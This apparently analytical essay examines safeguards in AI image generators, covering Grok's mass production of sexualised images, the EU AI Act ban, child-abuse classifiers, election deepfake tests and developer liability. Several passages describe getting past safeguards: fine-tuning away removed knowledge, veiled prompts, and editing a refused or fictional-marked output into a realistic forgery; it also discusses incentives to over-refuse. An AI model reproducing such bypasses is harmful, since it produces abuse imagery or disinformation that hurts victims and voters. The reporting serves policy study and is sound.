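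Removing knowledge from a finished model has not proved much more durable. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Results for images are somewhat more encouraging. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit pictures but still let the model learn from harmless ones. A model that resisted all fine-tuning would be useless to an illustrator who wanted to teach it a house style.

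*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* concludes that filtering the training data, which had seemed the most durable approach, may add little or no resistance of its own. Its experiments used little compute to make an unfiltered model about as resistant as the filtered ones that O'Brien and colleagues had trained, by changing the model's parameterisation (the way its weights encode its behaviour). The unfiltered model still had the dangerous knowledge, but each training step changed its answers differently. If the paper's conclusion is right, the number of training steps a model withstands is a poor measure of what it has forgotten.

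Few developers publish tests of how well their safeguards last. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed ten popular open video models and found that none of the developers mentioned such a test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes built-in safeguards for open models as promising but at an early stage. For now, a developer who publishes a model that can generate explicit images should assume that someone will use it to make them.

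### What honest users would lose

If developers stopped publishing weights, research would suffer first. Amara's and Saha's teams altered copies of Stable Diffusion and discovered how much damage concept erasure does, and Ko and Kim tested their watermark on the same model. Outsiders can't do such experiments on a model they can reach only through a company's website. François, Péran and colleagues argue in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) that such independent scrutiny makes AI safer.

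Restricting open models would also reduce privacy. Rescorla notes that a court ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 20 million chat logs in its dispute with the New York Times. A therapist who summarises notes with a model on her own computer doesn't have to send them to anyone.

Running a model locally also gives people control over it. François and colleagues point out that developers can choose their own safety tools and avoid unexpected updates. An illustrator halfway through a book can keep using the same version, and an artist who draws nudes doesn't need a company's permission. Open models can also be cheaper because they run on ordinary hardware and users aren't tied to one supplier.

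François and colleagues also quote the American cybersecurity agency CISA on security tools, where the consensus is that publishing them helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. The comparison works less well for sexual fakes, because the benefits of open image models go mostly to people other than the victims. A company can use an open hacking tool to find weaknesses in its own network, but a woman can't use an image generator to protect herself from fake nudes.

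A developer could preserve many of those benefits by publishing a model that can't draw naked bodies, although someone could eventually train the ability back in. Kamachee and colleagues also suggest releasing a model in stages. The developer first offers it through a hosted service, then lets customers fine-tune it there, and publishes the weights only after learning how people misuse it. A large company could afford this, but a university laboratory might not be able to run the service long enough to learn much.

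## Two cases compared: sexual images of real people and fake election images

The largest known burst of fake sexualised pictures of real people came from a product that the company behind it hosted and controlled, so the company could have blocked the pictures at every stage.

### The Grok episode

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where anyone can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result. According to TechSpot, xAI gave Grok a "spicy mode" for adult content in August 2025. In late December, X users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Requests surged after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more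 than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many of the images generated by Grok were sexual. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, also gives an estimate.

| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
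|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in all |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million in all |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |

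The newspaper used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The estimates are closer than they seem. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of 53% is 43%, close to the newspaper's 41%. The Center's figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in swimwear or underwear.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages could widen that range. It is impossible to tell from any of the three counts who had consented. Some users presumably put themselves or willing friends in bikinis as a joke, as Musk did. But even if only a tenth of the newspaper's 1.8 million pictures were made without consent, that would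 be 180,000 pictures.

The surge also suggests that many casual abusers had not already been making such pictures with other tools, even though nudify apps and open models were available throughout December. Grok's output rose fourteenfold once people saw how easy it was to use. This evidence is imperfect, because Musk's post started a fashion and the counts cover only what Grok posted publicly.

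### What the restrictions achieved

On 8 January, X let only paying users generate images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that payment details were unlikely to help identify abusers, because people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods.

The following week X barred everyone from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also promised to block such pictures more widely in places where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The ban didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

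For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested whether Grok would still make such images. Malwarebytes reports that it did so for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance in samples of this size. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Products from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

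The reporters volunteered the fact that would justify a refusal, which a fraudster asking for Tom's email would hide. Competitors' refusals show that the safeguard already existed and that a general-purpose product could use it, so Grok's failure is weak evidence about the limits of design.

Later evidence suggests that the problem shrank but did not disappear. In June 2026 WIRED found sexual deepfakes of prominent women still hosted on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that the people making them had learned to use veiled descriptions instead of direct requests. One of the women was the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, so the same image can belong to both cases.

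### The European prohibition

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make such images, under an amendment to the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the ban was not in the European Commission's November 2025 proposal. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026.

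The law prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

1. The system is intended to make such material, as a nudify app is.
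2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The law's preamble lists measures that could count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. It makes none compulsory. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

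The ban applies only to images that show explicit activity or exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts. It leaves out realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered, so it would not apply to many of the Grok bikini pictures in the January counts. National laws on privacy or a person's right to their own image might still apply to those pictures.

### How vague is "reasonable and adequate"?

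Providers have to guess from the wording how much failure the law allows. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble also accepts a sufficient reduction. Grok in January would have failed either standard, because its competitors were refusing the same requests. A product with better safeguards is harder to judge. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, about one provocative sexual prompt in 193 produced a prohibited picture. If attempts were independent and nobody suspended the account, someone who sent about 575 similar prompts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one such picture. A regulator could reasonably call that outcome reproducible, or could decide that the safeguards are adequate because a user would need so many attempts.

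How the law applies to open-weight models is also unclear, because it depends on what users can do without "significant technical modification". Training a model on explicit pictures presumably counts as significant, but installing an add-on file that someone else trained takes only minutes. The preamble says that corrective measures should take account of how the developer released the system, including open-source release, but it gives no threshold.

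There is a good case for leaving the standard open. A fixed failure rate would need a fixed test, and developers could tune their filters to pass it. A standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as competitors improve, without a new law. But the law penalises companies only for blocking too little. A company that refuses every picture containing bare skin breaks no rule in this amendment, so cautious companies have a strong incentive to over-refuse. The European Union addresses this concern by excluding cartoonish pictures, invented people, and edits that only change the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture from the ban. Companies can safely allow these images, but the amendment doesn't require them to.

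### What a strict block costs

How much honest users lose depends on which pictures the company blocks.

| Rule | Abuse it would miss | What honest users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| No nudity | Humiliating pictures of clothed people | Life drawing, anatomy, art history and erotic pictures of invented people |
| No realistic nudity of identifiable people | Bikini pictures, and victims whom the filter doesn't recognise as real | Pictures that adults want of themselves, and some medical images |
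| No edit that exposes more of a person in an uploaded photograph | Fakes of celebrities made from a typed name | The same pictures, plus trying on swimwear |

A company could combine the last two rules, which would cover most fake nudes and barely affect the painter, the anatomist and the art historian. People with a good reason to want a realistic nude of a real adult would lose most. For example, a surgeon might want to show a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction, and an adult performer might want to sell synthetic pictures of herself. The European law allows both if the person pictured has given explicit consent.

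The product still can't detect consent. The software can't distinguish a woman uploading a photograph of herself from a former boyfriend uploading the same one. Under the European law, consent must also cover the particular picture, so a woman who agreed to a picture of herself in a swimsuit has not agreed to a nude one.

A general image product can reasonably refuse all these requests without determining who consented. Even on the generous assumption that nine in ten requests for a realistic nude of a real adult have that person's consent, the rule for when to answer still favours refusal if one fake made without consent does more than nine times as much harm as one wanted picture does good. Most people would probably accept that it does, given how badly such a fake can hurt its victim and how little most honest users lose by going without. The surgeon and the performer could use a specialised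 product that checks consent. Under the law, systems intended for intimate images are expected to have reliable means of collecting and proving consent.

### Child abuse images

Consent is irrelevant to sexual images of children, because a child can't give it. No legitimate use requires generating such images either. A researcher may need to study how abusers work, and a novelist may need to write about abuse, but neither needs a new image of it. A guardrail can therefore aim to block all such images without weighing their benefits.

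Although the rule is simple, honest users can still lose something when software mistakes a permitted picture for a prohibited one. A parent might want to brighten a photograph of a toddler in a paddling pool, or an adult who looks young might want to edit a beach picture. These mistakes have worse consequences than most over-refusals because a wrong flag can lead to a suspended account or a report to the authorities.

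OpenAI's most recent measures reflect this. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, announced a new, more precise classifier, guidance for developers and tools for investigators. Newsroom America reports that the classifier also indicates whether a picture may be AI-generated, which could help investigators work out whether there is a child to rescue. The same article reports that SafetyKit, a company that tested the classifier, found it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. Drawings are a useful test because they can be made without a photograph of a real child.

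ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that to get access to the classifier, an organisation must be able to review flagged pictures and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. ROOST, which makes free safety software, offers a tool that does both. Without such a tool, a small company might receive alerts it could not handle properly. The review requirement also means that a person checks the software's guess before a user is accused. OpenAI has also begun exchanging warning signs with other platforms through an industry programme called Lantern, which makes it harder for someone banned from one service to move to another.

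Testing is the hardest part of this category. Testers normally check whether a model can make a prohibited picture by asking for one. If the model produces it, the tester has created illegal material. Creţu and colleagues therefore had to use images of children wearing glasses as a substitute. Testers of adult images can easily avoid this problem by using a willing volunteer or an invented woman, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did.

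The new European law partly solves this. Its ban on child abuse material doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had legal authority to act. The preamble gives testing a system's compliance as an example. But the defence has to exist in national law, so testers' legal protection may vary between member states. In the United States, OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states both to make sure their laws apply fully to AI systems and to encourage "rigorous and robust safety efforts by responsible providers". A legislature that does only the first might deter the companies most willing to look for failures.

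Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing the model's refusals and the classifier separately. They can check whether the model refuses a prompt without letting it generate an image, and have an authorised body test the classifier on known images. Neither test shows what the model would generate if a disguised prompt got through. As a result, the public evidence on how well safeguards work is among the weakest for this category, even though its rule is the clearest. The public learned about Grok's failure from images Grok had already posted.

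### Election images in 2026

The Brennan Center researchers found that the chatbots they tested failed to recognise generated pictures. They also tested how the chatbots handled false claims and whether image tools would make fakes. They ran the main study between February and August 2026.

For the text test, they posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, borrowing claims from the social media accounts of election deniers. All six chatbots disputed every theory, even under repeated pressure. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism while presenting the facts, which research suggests is more persuasive than scolding. They were less reliable about details, and half of all answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker wouldn't rig an election, but added that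 ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

Next, the researchers asked the chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence that would support the same theories. Most refused because they recognised the purpose. Grok warned that some of the images could lead to civil unrest but wrote the prompts, noting that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity.

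When the researchers gave such prompts to tools that make pictures, video and sound, every tool produced convincing fakes. Ahmed describes fakes of a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials that nobody had asked for. Because the researchers were trying to get fakes, the results show that anyone persistent can make them, but don't measure how often an ordinary request produces one.

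Chatbots probably did better with text because a false claim is visible in the words. If a question assumes that voting machines are rigged, the model can check that claim against the information it has. A picture of someone putting ballots in a box contains no claim until someone adds a caption. The scene might also be legal, since some states allow people to deliver other voters' ballots.

Familiarity also helped with the text, because the conspiracy theories in the study had circulated for years and fact-checkers had answered them many times. New accusations are harder to handle. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and that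 AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods.

### What changed by October

In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) retested six image generators just before the midterm elections and found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. ChatGPT had sometimes made realistic fakes in the spring, but in October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI did worse than in April, when it had refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting. This time it produced one, though some of the text was garbled.

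For comparison, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts on each of four tools before the 2024 presidential election and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. The prompts and products were different, so that figure can't be used as a baseline for measuring progress.

Two failures from the 2026 study show how a partial answer can be edited into a harmful one. ChatGPT's slower, thinking version refused to make a Homeland Security memo but offered a joke version from the "Department of Hypothetical Security", marked as fictional. The researchers accepted, then had the instant version remove the mark and restore the real department's name. In the other case, a tool from the video company Runway drew a person tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, and Gemini put the ballots back when asked.

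Both substitutes were sensible answers to the original request, but they failed because a forger needed only one small edit to turn them into the fake. A cartoon is a stronger substitute because turning it into a convincing photograph requires redrawing the whole picture, and any tool that would do that would probably have drawn the fake in the first place. By October, neither of OpenAI's two versions produced a realistic memo. The instant version drew it as a cartoon, and the thinking version refused.

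### Satire, journalism and campaign speech

Some honest users would lose very little by using a cartoon instead of a realistic image. The Texas Tribune describes examples from Texas politics in 2026, including an advertisement that showed Donald Trump as a baby and a video from Senator John Cornyn that portrayed a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a show dog. Nobody could mistake either for news, and a drawing would probably make the same joke.

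Other political speech depends on realism. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an advertisement in which a synthetic Talarico read posts from X aloud. PolitiFact notes that Talarico wrote the posts but never made the recording. Supporters could call the advertisement an illustrated quotation, while critics could reply that it gave viewers a false memory of how he had said the words. A cartoon version would remove the deception and most of the force. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that is a gain. A documentary maker reconstructing an attack on a polling station, or a teacher preparing a lesson on spotting fakes, would lose more from being limited to cartoons, which wouldn't serve either purpose.

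Blocking by name is cruder, because a picture of a politician at a protest could be satire, a campaign poster or a forgery, and the politician's name is not enough to tell which. After Sora launched in 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok drew anything, Sora was highly restrictive, and ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the people. Whether a cartoonist could mock a public figure therefore depended on the product and the figure.

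The best evidence on how much honest speech a broad block would remove is the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Half were not deceptive. For the deceptive ones, the researchers estimated that similar content could have been made cheaply without AI. If those cases are typical, a block on political pictures would remove about one honest use for every deceptive one, and many of the deceivers could make similar content without AI. The list includes only uses that someone noticed and recorded, which probably favours striking examples. Image models have also improved since 2024. An old photograph with a false caption may still mislead people as well as a fake picture of a riot, but forging a convincing federal memo with the right seal used to take some skill.

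The same analysis treats sexual images of people who didn't consent as a real danger of generative AI. Treating the two cases differently is reasonable because someone who wants voters to believe a lie has many ways to spread it, while making a fake nude of a classmate depends much more on the technology.

### The two harms side by side

| | Sexual images of real people | Fake election images |
|---|---|---|
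| Does the harm show in the content? | Partly: nudity shows, but consent doesn't | Rarely: most of it comes from the caption and the timing |
| How many honest uses overlap? | Few, if the block covers only realistic nudity of real people | Many, including satire, teaching, journalism and campaigning |
| Can anyone identify the victim? | Usually, because the victim is in the picture | Often not, because the people deceived are voters |
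| Does a substitute serve the user? | A different picture serves few honest users, but few ask | A cartoon serves many satirists, but not people who need realism |

A woman shown in a fake nude can report it, refuse consent in advance, or give a company a photograph to match against. Voters can't do the equivalent for a picture of invented ballot fraud, because the person shown stuffing a drop box may not exist and the thousands of people the picture misleads don't know they are victims. A real politician shown in a fake can complain, but so can one who dislikes a fair caricature. Acting on complaints will therefore protect victims of fake sexual images, but it may silence critics when the images are political.

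Substitutes also work less well for sexual images of real people than for fake election images. Someone who asks Grok to put a colleague in a bikini and gets a leotard instead has still received a sexualised picture of her. Slightly more modest clothing does little to reduce the harm, so the acceptable substitute is usually the unedited photograph. With election pictures, changing the style can remove the danger while keeping the joke.

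These differences favour a firm block on sexual images, with exceptions in products that verify consent, and narrower measures for election pictures. A company could refuse prompts that announce an intention to deceive, as most of the chatbots did, and refuse forged official documents, which have fewer honest uses than pictures of politicians. It could turn other realistic scenes of election fraud into cartoons and leave ordinary satire alone. A forger could still make an innocent-looking crowd scene and add a false caption.

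### Should the maker pay?

In January, X held that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content should face the same consequences as people who upload it. In November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sought to hold the companies responsible too, suing X and SpaceX over Grok's sexualised images, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. Their central allegation is that nudity was an intended feature, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner had already reached a preliminary view that xAI may have broken the law by not building in proper safeguards from the start, according to InternetUA.

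The first argument for making developers liable is that they can prevent the harm most easily. A victim can do almost nothing, and the police would have to trace thousands of users one at a time, but the company could have stopped most of the pictures with a filter that its competitors already had. Liability would also correct the company's incentives, since engagement on X reached a record during the surge, by the company's own account, while the women in the pictures suffered the harm. The company also did more than supply a tool, because Grok's own account published the pictures. American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but that protection is harder to apply when the company's model made the picture.

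American courts have a well-known way of deciding whether someone was careless. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is at fault if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. For Grok, B was the cost of a filter plus a few lost honest uses, P was close to certainty, and L was large. The formula gives the same answer as the rule for when a product should respond to a request, as long as B includes what honest users lose.

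A company won't necessarily count the value its users lose when it blocks pictures, and this is the most serious objection to liability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an image company earns £1 million a year from political pictures, that its users value those pictures at £20 million, and that it expects one lawsuit a year over a fake, costing £2 million. It will stop making political pictures, which saves it a net £1 million but loses its users £20 million in value. Because the company pays for harm it fails to prevent but bears none of its users' loss when it refuses to draw satire, it has a reason to block far more than Hand's formula would require.

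Limiting what the company must do can reduce this problem. The European law makes providers of general-purpose systems responsible for having adequate safeguards, not for every picture that gets past them, and it applies only to content with few legitimate uses. A company that overreacts to such a duty on sexual images mostly refuses pictures that hardly anyone should be making. Liability also gives the company a reason to keep records and fix failures quickly. It won't reach an anonymous developer who publishes an open model and has no money to pay damages, but most people who used Grok that January wanted a tool that worked in a reply on X.

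The same duty would be much riskier for election images. A court would have to decide which images were deceptive enough to require a safeguard, and candidates would often have the strongest reason to sue. The company would then have to defend images such as a picture of the president as a baby, or refuse to generate them to avoid the legal costs.
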